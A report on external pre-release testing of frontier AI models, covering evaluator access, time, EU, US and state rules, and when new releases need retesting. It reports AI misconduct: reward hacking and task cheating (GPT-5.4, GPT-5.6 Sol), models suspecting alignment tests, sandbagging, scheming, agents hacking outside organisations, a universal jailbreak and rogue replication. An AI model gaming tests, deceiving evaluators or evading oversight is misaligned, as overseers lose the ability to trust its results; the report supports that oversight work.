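# External evaluation of AI models before release: access, timing and the testing of integrated systems

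## What external testing before release involves

In external testing before release, an outside organisation examines a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, before the public can use it. The testers look for dangerous abilities such as hacking, bad behaviour such as deceiving users, and weaknesses in the protections against misuse. These organisations, called external evaluators, may be nonprofits, companies or government institutes. Legal duties vary by place, but developers mostly give evaluators access voluntarily, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

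Suppose a developer sells a chat service under a single name. The service uses two models, which are trained neural networks that turn a user's text into an answer. One is small and cheap to run, and the other is larger and slower but handles hard questions better. Software called a router sends each request to one of the models based on its content. A filter scans requests and answers and blocks anything that looks like help with, say, growing a pathogen. The whole service is an integrated system, and each part that someone could in principle test alone is a component.

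The service's safeguards, the measures against harmful use, include the filter, the refusals that the developer trained into both models, and the monitoring of user accounts. If the service can also browse the web or run code, it needs agent software (also called a scaffold or harness), a program around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. Agent software can change what a model is able to do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated hacking exercises when its agent software preserved the relevant details of a long session.

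### From training to release

When a developer trains a replacement for a large model, the training takes weeks or months, and engineers save versions of the new model, called checkpoints, along the way. An early checkpoint may already have most of the finished model's knowledge but lack its training in refusing harmful requests. The developer's staff test checkpoints as they appear, and at some point they give one or more to outside testers.

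Developers differ in which versions of a model they give to outside testers. For its o3 model, OpenAI gave assessors early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates, according to the company's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Before GPT-4o came out, more than 100 outside red teamers, people who probe a model by hand for harmful output, tested successive snapshots over several months, according to OpenAI's entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. By contrast, outsiders until recently often worked on the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Testing that late leaves little time to fix problems, though an earlier checkpoint may differ from the model that customers get.

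After the evaluators report their findings, the developer decides whether to release the model as planned, strengthen the filter, limit who gets access or hold the model back. The developer usually publishes a system card with the release, which describes the model and how it was tested. OpenAI includes summaries of outside assessments in its system cards and lets assessors publish fuller reports once it has reviewed and approved them, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

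After release, the developer may add a web search tool, let the model take in longer documents or adjust the router, and any of these changes can make an earlier test result out of date. Work by people outside the company can also make results out of date. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists new third-party agent software and newly discovered ways around safeguards among the events that might justify testing again.

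### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Most of its past work measured what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to AI research. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as a model covertly working against its developer in pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. SecureBio works on biological risks, and OpenAI uses SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test among other outside evaluations.

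Two government bodies do similar work with a broader scope. The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests whether models can help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks or act autonomously. It also tests their effects on society, such as manipulation, and the strength of their safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, concentrates on national security. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That announcement covers agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since 2024, which continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*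 (2026).

For the imaginary chat service, a developer might arrange four kinds of test, none of which could replace the others. SecureBio could question the large model about virology, and METR could set it long programming tasks. Apollo could build situations in which deceiving the developer would give the model an advantage, and the UK institute could attack the filter.

### What the tests measure

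A capability test measures what a model can do when a competent person tries to get its best performance. A behaviour test measures what the model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it lies about a task it failed. A safeguard test measures how much effort an attacker needs to get harmful help from the product.

The AI Security Institute uses large sets of automatically graded questions, and exercises in which an agent must break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of text. Experts also probe the model by hand. The slowest and most expensive method is the human uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. This method comes closest to measuring what usually matters, which is how much the model adds to what a person could already do. Automated tests are quick and broad, but the institute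 warns against basing strong claims on them alone.

If a tester asks the chat service how to make a pathogen more transmissible and gets nothing useful, the large model may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but be trained to decline. The filter may also have blocked the answer, or the router may have sent the question to the small model. The tester sees the same unhelpful reply in every case, but the risks are quite different, because an attacker may get past a filter but cannot extract knowledge the model doesn't have. Evaluators who measure capability therefore often ask for a safeguards-off version, one with the refusals or filters removed.

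A model's first attempt at a task rarely shows the most it can do, so testers try to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview from June 2023, Beth Barnes described one of the earliest cases. Her team gave GPT-4 a task, such as setting up a server with a copy of itself, and watched where it failed. They then considered whether a slightly different tool would have let it succeed, supplied that tool and tried again. Sometimes they had the model produce several options and picked the best, or corrected a particular kind of mistake by hand. They were imitating what further training might achieve, since they could not do that training themselves.

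The results of external testing depend heavily on how much money and time testers spend. OpenAI cites a test by the UK institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the score was a lower bound on what the model could do.

### How a result can mislead

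A false negative is a test result that misses a danger. The obvious cause is weak elicitation. The model may also have refused the task, or the task may have been impossible because someone left out a file. A more unusual possibility is sandbagging, where the model does badly on purpose.

A false positive is a test result that indicates a danger where there is none, or exaggerates one. This can happen when a model has seen the answers in its training data, or when it exploits a flaw in the scoring to get credit for work it didn't do, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, and that the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers disallowed the successes that came from reward hacking. Evaluators can also overestimate a model by tuning their prompts on the same tasks they later use for the score. The AI Security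 Institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

The most common error in safeguard testing is to try an attack that is too weak and conclude that the filter is strong. An evaluator can also make the opposite error by giving the attacker a larger budget than any real attacker would have.

Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for behaviour tests, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and act accordingly. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 in a setting where high scores might have led the developer to block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its written reasoning showed clear signs in 52% of the samples that it suspected an alignment test, against none in the comparison condition. Who the model believes is asking may also matter. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports on work by the nonprofit lab Transluce in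 which models grew somewhat more cautious when they believed they were talking to staff of an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. Still, a good result in a behaviour test is weaker evidence than a good result in a safeguard test of similar size. OpenAI's playbook leaves open how outsiders should evaluate such tendencies.

### What outsiders add

Developers test their own models extensively and know them better than anyone, but they also have a launch date and a product to sell. An outside evaluator can check the developer's claims without that commercial interest. The evaluator can also, as the AI Security Institute notes, choose which risks to examine, and that choice affects the results.

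Outsiders also know things that a developer's staff may not. Government evaluators, for example, can draw on secret intelligence about what attackers want and can do. New testers also find weaknesses that earlier ones missed. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. But outsiders can't always run the tests themselves. When OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its downloadable gpt-oss models could become after hostile retraining, it did the retraining itself because few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment. It had outsiders review the method, and their comments led to changes in the procedure.

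Public trust is another reason for external testing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that a developer cannot publish all safety-relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. An external evaluator can see this material and share its conclusions with the public.

External testing depends on the evaluator being independent, and critics doubt that many are. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives see existing evaluators as too close to the top companies, with staff moving between the two. METR accepts free model access from developers but no payment. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors regardless of their results, and some decline. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter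 with more than 100 signatories, would rule out ownership by a frontier company, other significant business with it and any reward that depends on the findings. The letter also asks for evaluators to have full editorial control, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's right to approve publications. Reliance on developers for access may be a bigger problem than payment. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because developers grant access voluntarily, evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

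A finding also does not oblige anyone to act. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* reviewed 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. Companies gave no specific public response to 154 of them (86%). They may have fixed some of these problems quietly, but outsiders have no way to know. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI still receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than many other products people rely on.

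### From GPT-4 to routine use

External testing before release is only a few years old. In early 2023 Barnes's team, then part of the Alignment Research Center and now METR, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to gain resources and copy themselves. A human had to stand in for the web browser, and the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released was more capable than the one the team had tested. In 2024 critics complained that developers hardly used external evaluators before release, and METR's list of evaluation reports has no entry between March 2023 and August 2024. The list has nine reports for 2025, three of them on Chinese models that METR examined without the companies' involvement, and two for 2026 up to September. No report on the list covers a Google model. The list understates METR's work, which also included measuring models such as GPT-5.4 and reviewing developers' own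 risk assessments, but it gives a fair idea of how uneven the coverage is. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also began embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that OpenAI's version fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged.

The pace of releases now limits the time available for external testing. The AI Security Institute estimates that its most thorough tests take several weeks, but some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting only days. They also often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limits.

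Bundling several components into one service also makes external testing harder. An evaluator who has only the chat window of the imaginary service may be unable to tell which of the two models wrote an answer, or whether the filter altered it. If the developer adjusts the router a month later, a dangerous question that used to go to the small model may start going to the large one, although neither model has changed.

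## What rules and agreements require

No statute in force in the EU, the UK or the United States explicitly requires developers to have outsiders test a model before release. The closest thing to such a requirement is an appendix to a European code of practice that companies can choose whether to sign. US federal policy relies on developers voluntarily giving the government access, though in June 2026 the government also showed that it could take a model off the market. State laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and follow them, so the exact wording of those plans matters.

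### The duty in the EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk", to evaluate them and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, and the Act's preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing", which seems to let a company do all the testing itself.

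The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is stricter. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter (European Commission, July 2025) requires a signatory to have qualified independent outsiders, as well as its own staff, evaluate the model. The signatory must complete the risk assessment, including these evaluations, before it puts the model on the EU market.

The duty applies to each systemic risk separately. Every signatory has to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation. On the natural reading, a company that hires a firm to test only for hacking has not yet met the duty for manipulation.

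Outside evaluators need expertise in the risk in question, experience of testing models and proper information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they will see. None of these conditions concerns independence. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is now trying to fill that gap with a scoring system for evaluators. It put a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop in July 2026. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Commission's October report on the workshop, describes the aim as evaluators free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. These are the office's current views and may change.

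### When a signatory may do without outsiders

Appendix 3.5 has two exceptions, one of which is for a "similarly safe or safer model". To use it, the company chooses a "safe reference model" to compare its own model with. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have passed the Code's full risk assessment, with the report already submitted to the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the company built it, and have no other reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

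The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could be expected to raise the risk materially, and the company has no other grounds for thinking the risk has risen.

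The Code's wording of this exception is looser than the summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which compared eight companies' testing practices with this part of the Code and described the exception as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". Under the Code, the company makes the comparison itself and may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. It must leave a wide safety margin for measurement error and gaps in its knowledge, but a model from before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if it never went through the Code's risk assessment.

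For the imaginary chat service, a cheaper version of the small model might well qualify. A new large model that does clearly better on hacking benchmarks would not, unless the developer could show that the gain was minor and harmless. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to carry out the parts of the assessment it skipped.

The other exception is for a company that looks for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. It must start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. Even after such a search, it must treat the lack of outside evidence as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The appendix leaves open what happens when a qualified evaluator is available but rejects the company's terms, for example on publication.

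A company that uses either exception must justify it in its Model Report, the safety file it sends to the AI Office. Anyone judging whether a release complied should therefore look for that justification first, although the public may see only a summary of the report.

### What the evaluators must receive

Appendix 3.4 sets out what any evaluation team needs, and Appendix 3.5 extends those requirements to external evaluators. They must get "adequate access", which includes, as appropriate, the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), gradients (which show how changes to the model would alter its output), the raw scores used to choose its words, and its written reasoning. They must also get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version "if it exists".

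The words "as appropriate" let a company argue that a particular test does not need gradients, or that handing over so much would put the model's security at risk. The company would find it harder to argue that a test of dangerous knowledge does not need the version with safeguards off. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to minimise the risk of underestimating the model. They must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse it, and use tools and agent software like those customers will have.

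The Code requires enough time to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and methods, considerably longer than the few days some testers reported in 2026. A shorter window is not automatically a breach, because the Code introduces the figure with "for example". A novel method may need longer.

Evaluators are also entitled to relevant information, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and earlier test results. They need enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and help from engineers to find bugs or refusals that lower a score. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's responses without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise it could learn the test questions, which would make them unreliable for testing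 later models.

### Who the Code binds

Signing the Code is voluntary. In April 2026, the European Commission's overview, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, the one relevant here. Meta was not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still satisfy Article 55, but they can try to do so by other means and have made no commitment on outside evaluators or the 20 days. The Commission has said it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code.

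The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers of models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying in September 2026 that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases".

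So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of the most capable models, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that requests had covered "external evaluation", security and the monitoring of use. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. AI agents from both companies had hacked into outside organisations, and the AI Office found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

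Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts a developer's testing outside the office's authority. If they are right, the office could check whether a company had arranged an outside evaluation before a release, but might struggle to act on what happens inside the company while it is still testing a model. The Commission has also obtained access by agreement. On 1 June 2026, before its enforcement powers began, it confirmed a deal for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to PPC Land (2026).

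### Federal access in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs officials to develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency, in consultation with other officials, determines whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". A model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of virology would not be covered.

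A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for its secrets and intellectual property. Law firms differ on when that period ends. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says it ends when the model is released to "trusted partners", selected organisations that get the model early, and Pillsbury reads the order the same way. King & Spalding counts the 30 days back from public release. On Taft's reading, the government has to finish before the partners start. If it takes the full 30 days, the developer must have the model ready for testing well over a month before launch to give the partners useful time with it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider building the access period into their release schedules.

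The order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and called such oversight government overreach. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, however, taking part might become close to compulsory in practice, because a company that declined would risk its reputation and invite national security scrutiny. An earlier plan had allowed for a 90-day review, according to the same analysis.

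Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

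The case for that view is strong with respect to the government's power. A developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks is unlikely to treat a request for early access as optional. But an ordinary licensing system has published criteria and decisions that applicants can challenge. Developers here have neither in any clear form, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. An outside evaluator cannot tell which tests, if any, would satisfy the government.

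CAISI's testing agreements with developers are separate from the order and also voluntary. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the government access to major new models before and after release. The agreements cover a wider range of national security risks than the order's hacking benchmarks do, but they don't give nonprofit evaluators such as METR any right of access.

### State laws and company frameworks

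California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how they use third parties to assess those risks and their protections against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report stating how far third-party evaluators were involved, though they can lawfully report that none were. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect in January 2027 and follows the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

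SB 53 also requires the company to follow its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so the conditions a company writes into its framework partly determine what the law requires of it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for third parties to test a model's dangerous capabilities if OpenAI judges that the release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". OpenAI could therefore release a model without such a test and still comply if it had judged the test unnecessary or impractical. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, have a similar gap, because signatories agreed to consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate".

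Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as a significant step beyond California and New York. The revenue threshold is again $500 million. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

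The auditor must be independent and suitably experienced, and must get access to all necessary materials, according to DLA Piper (2026). Developers will have to publish redacted versions of the audit reports, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Most model evaluators can't count on both this level of access and publication. But the audit is annual and isn't tied to any release. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audit also checks a company against its own standards. An auditor could therefore find a company fully compliant even if no outsider had tested its latest model, provided the company's framework allowed that.

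DLA Piper describe a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has passed a law that only orders a study of a similar scheme.

### The White House Accord, British testing and AEF-1

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document has four layers: a company should have internal controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee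 all of this.

Under the accord, outsiders therefore examine the company's controls. That could include testing a model before release, but a company could also comply through a yearly review of procedures. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding and the signatories accepted that legislation might eventually make sense. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. That same month, some developers made separate promises about embedded assessment, and the AI Office has scheduled a workshop on the subject for January 2027.

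In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers and cannot compel them to hand over a model. After the 2024 election, the UK Government promised binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful systems, but the institute's testing remains voluntary.

Evaluators have also written their own standard, AEF-1, through the AI Evaluator Forum. It sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for third-party evaluations. The standard has no legal force, but evaluators can use it in negotiations, and readers can use it to judge the terms an evaluator worked under. A developer and an evaluator could also write the Code's 20 business days into a contract, even for a model that is never sold in Europe.

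### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Binding? | Trigger | Time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 | Voluntary to sign; the Commission monitors signatories' adherence | New model with systemic risk, unless an exception applies | At least 20 business days, as an example | "Adequate", with internals and safeguards-off version as appropriate | Report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
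| US executive order, June 2026 | No, though critics see licensing in practice | Advanced hacking ability | Up to 30 days | Government access to the model | Benchmarks classified |
| CAISI testing agreements | Voluntary | Major new models | No public minimum | Before and after release | No general public duty |
| California SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | New frontier model from a large developer | None | None required | Extent of third-party involvement |
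| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Similar to California | None | None required | Similar to California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes; audits from January 2028 | Each year, for large developers | Yearly | All materials the auditor needs | Redacted audit report |
| White House Accord | No | Training and deploying frontier models | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| UK AI Security Institute testing | No | Agreement with the developer | By agreement | By agreement | Selected results |
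| AEF-1 | No | Adoption by the parties | By agreement | Minimum conditions | Transparency conditions |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Own policy; California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks | OpenAI judges deeper testing warranted, "when available and feasible" | None | Not specified | OpenAI reviews and approves assessors' reports |

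## Deciding which releases need a new evaluation

Most of these rules and agreements apply to every new or major model, but developers now release models faster than outsiders can test them thoroughly. An evaluator with limited staff has to decide which models get a full test, which get a brief one and which get none. Testing a model that barely differs from its predecessor wastes weeks of expert time, but skipping one that has changed more than it appears to can leave a dangerous ability undiscovered until after release.

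### How many releases get an outside test

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released at least 17 models between August 2025 and September 2026, more than one a month. This count comes mainly from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that the nonprofit METR updates as it measures new models. The table below includes each model from the three companies that METR added to the page from August 2025 onwards or listed there as not yet measured. It also includes two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, from METR's separate list of evaluation reports.

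| Developer | Models counted | Time horizon on METR's page | METR report on an evaluation done with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 6 | 3 (GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Anthropic | 7 | 5 | 1 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Google | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 13 | 4 |

METR publishes time horizons only once a model is public, so a figure on its page does not show that anyone tested the model before release. The four reports in the last column are better evidence of early access.

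The count leaves out unannounced updates and smaller models that METR never listed. After May 2026 it includes only the two models that METR evaluated before release, so it misses others from that summer and everything after September. It also covers only METR's evaluations. Apollo and the UK institute tested GPT-5.5, for example, but METR had no time horizon for it. The share of releases with some outside test is therefore higher than four in 17.

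METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models, so a model's absence from it is not evidence that anyone judged the model safe. METR tends to prioritize models whose results will be used to assess autonomy risks, and it sometimes measures a model out of curiosity.

### What full coverage would cost

If four developers each release a new model every six weeks, they make about 35 releases a year. Testing each one for 20 business days, the period the EU Code gives as an example, would take 700 working days. A team that works about 230 days a year can do 11 or 12 such evaluations, so covering every release for one risk area would take about three full-time teams. Covering all four of the Code's risks with separate specialists would take about twelve.

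Three teams per risk would still have no slack, and releases are unevenly spaced. METR added five models to its page in February 2026 and none in January or March. If all four developers launch in the same month, the teams would have to leave the fourth model for up to 20 business days, and it may be on sale by then. The teams would also have no time to build the harder tests that stronger models need. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the set had 31 tasks that would take a skilled human eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

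More computing power would speed up the evaluation only a little. To measure a model's time horizon, METR first sets up access and tries the model on a small set of tasks to choose the agent software and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, around 1,000 runs in all. These runs should take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair, and afterwards several people have to review the runs that look like cheating. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

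Shorter tests save time but may cover less. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for 10 business days and used five tasks. At 10 days per release, the four developers would need half as many teams. However, METR called the evaluation preliminary and focused on whether AI was dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to establish how well aligned the model was.

### Three policies

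An evaluator could test every release, test a release only when it differs enough from earlier ones, or test one model thoroughly and set a bound on what its successors could do.

If evaluators test every release, they don't have to guess in advance which models are different. This matters most for behaviour, which can change a lot even when capability barely does. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks more often than any public model that METR (2026) had tested with the same agent software, yet METR judged its ability at software and research tasks not significantly beyond the state of the art. An evaluator who looked only at capability scores might have skipped it. With a fixed staff, however, doubling the number of releases halves the time for each one, and at some point the tests become too limited to find much.

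Evaluators can reserve their effort for the models that seem to need it by setting a threshold of change, such as a 50% longer time horizon, and running the full evaluation only when a release crosses it. The EU Code's exception for similarly safe models works on the same principle, though with different criteria. But the evaluator has to know how much the model has improved before running the evaluation that would measure it. Quick benchmarks can stand in for the full test, but they are the tests that developers are most likely to have trained for.

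After testing GPT-5 in August 2025, METR concluded that further "incremental development" was unlikely to be dangerous. It defined this as a gain in capability no greater than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no meaningful change in architecture or in what the model could use. In its next report on an OpenAI model, METR called such definitions circular and said it would in future base them on inputs, such as calendar time or growth in computing power. Outsiders can track calendar time themselves but usually have to ask the developer about computing power.

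Setting a bound needs the fewest tests, because one evaluation can cover every model a developer releases over several months. But the bound depends on a forecast that may be wrong.

### How small steps add up

Suppose each release has a time horizon 15% longer than the one before, and a 50% increase triggers a full test. If the evaluator compares each release only with its predecessor, none of them triggers a test, even though the time horizon doubles after five releases (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01).

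| Release since the last full test | Gain on the previous release | Gain on the last fully tested model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 32% |
| 3 | 15% | 52% |
| 4 | 15% | 75% |
| 5 | 15% | 101% |

The remedy is to compare each release with the last fully evaluated model. The third release then crosses the trigger threshold, gets a full test and becomes the new reference, so the evaluator fully tests every third release. With four developers, this means about 12 full tests a year instead of 35. Twelve tests are roughly one team's work for each risk area.

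A 15% step is about what a developer gains in six weeks if its models' time horizon doubles every seven months, the rate METR found for 2019 to 2025. Progress has since been faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November a doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a six-week step is about 30% and two steps together come to about 70%, so every second release needs a full test. The four developers would then keep about one and a half teams busy per risk area. A 30% step would still be too small to trigger a test if each release were compared only with its predecessor.

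A percentage trigger also needs a measure on which equal percentage gains represent similar gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Outside that range, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to regular, so today's leading models are less affected. But an evaluator who based a trigger on how fast the models of 2023 and 2024 improved could have set it badly wrong.

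Changes to the test itself are a bigger problem. When METR expanded its test from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. That would have crossed a 50% trigger even though the model had not changed. The gap between o3 and GPT-5, METR's old yardstick for incremental progress, grew from 47% on the old tasks to 77% on the new ones. Statistical corrections can also matter. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, which is more than one step in the example.

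An evaluator who changes the tasks or the analysis therefore has to retest the reference model under the new version before comparing other models with it. This is possible only if the reference model is still available. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models on its new tasks, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. When evaluators agree terms for testing the next model, they might do well to ask for continued access to the last one they fully tested.

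Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while the time horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's estimates of human working time were systematically off. METR also notes that the errors in its estimates for different models are highly correlated, because they come largely from the choice of tasks. A rule such as "50% above the reference model" is therefore more reliable than a fixed danger threshold of, say, 20 hours.

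A change in capability should not be the only reason for a new evaluation. A developer can give a model new tools, change its architecture, weaken its safeguards or train it in a way that rewards hiding its reasoning, and its benchmark scores may hardly change. Any of these could justify testing the part that changed.

### How METR set a bound on OpenAI's later models

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, contains the most detailed public example of a bound. METR asked whether OpenAI's models could become able to do either of two dangerous things in the next six months: make AI researchers more than ten times faster, or acquire and keep the resources to run independently of people, which METR calls rogue replication.

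METR first ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its tasks and fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the time a skilled human needs. The curve gave the model a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a human 2 hours 42 minutes, about 18% longer than GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. The 95% confidence interval, which reflects how much the estimate depends on the particular tasks and runs, went from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The result lay between the predictions of a seven-month and a four-month doubling time, and METR saw no sign that the trend had broken.

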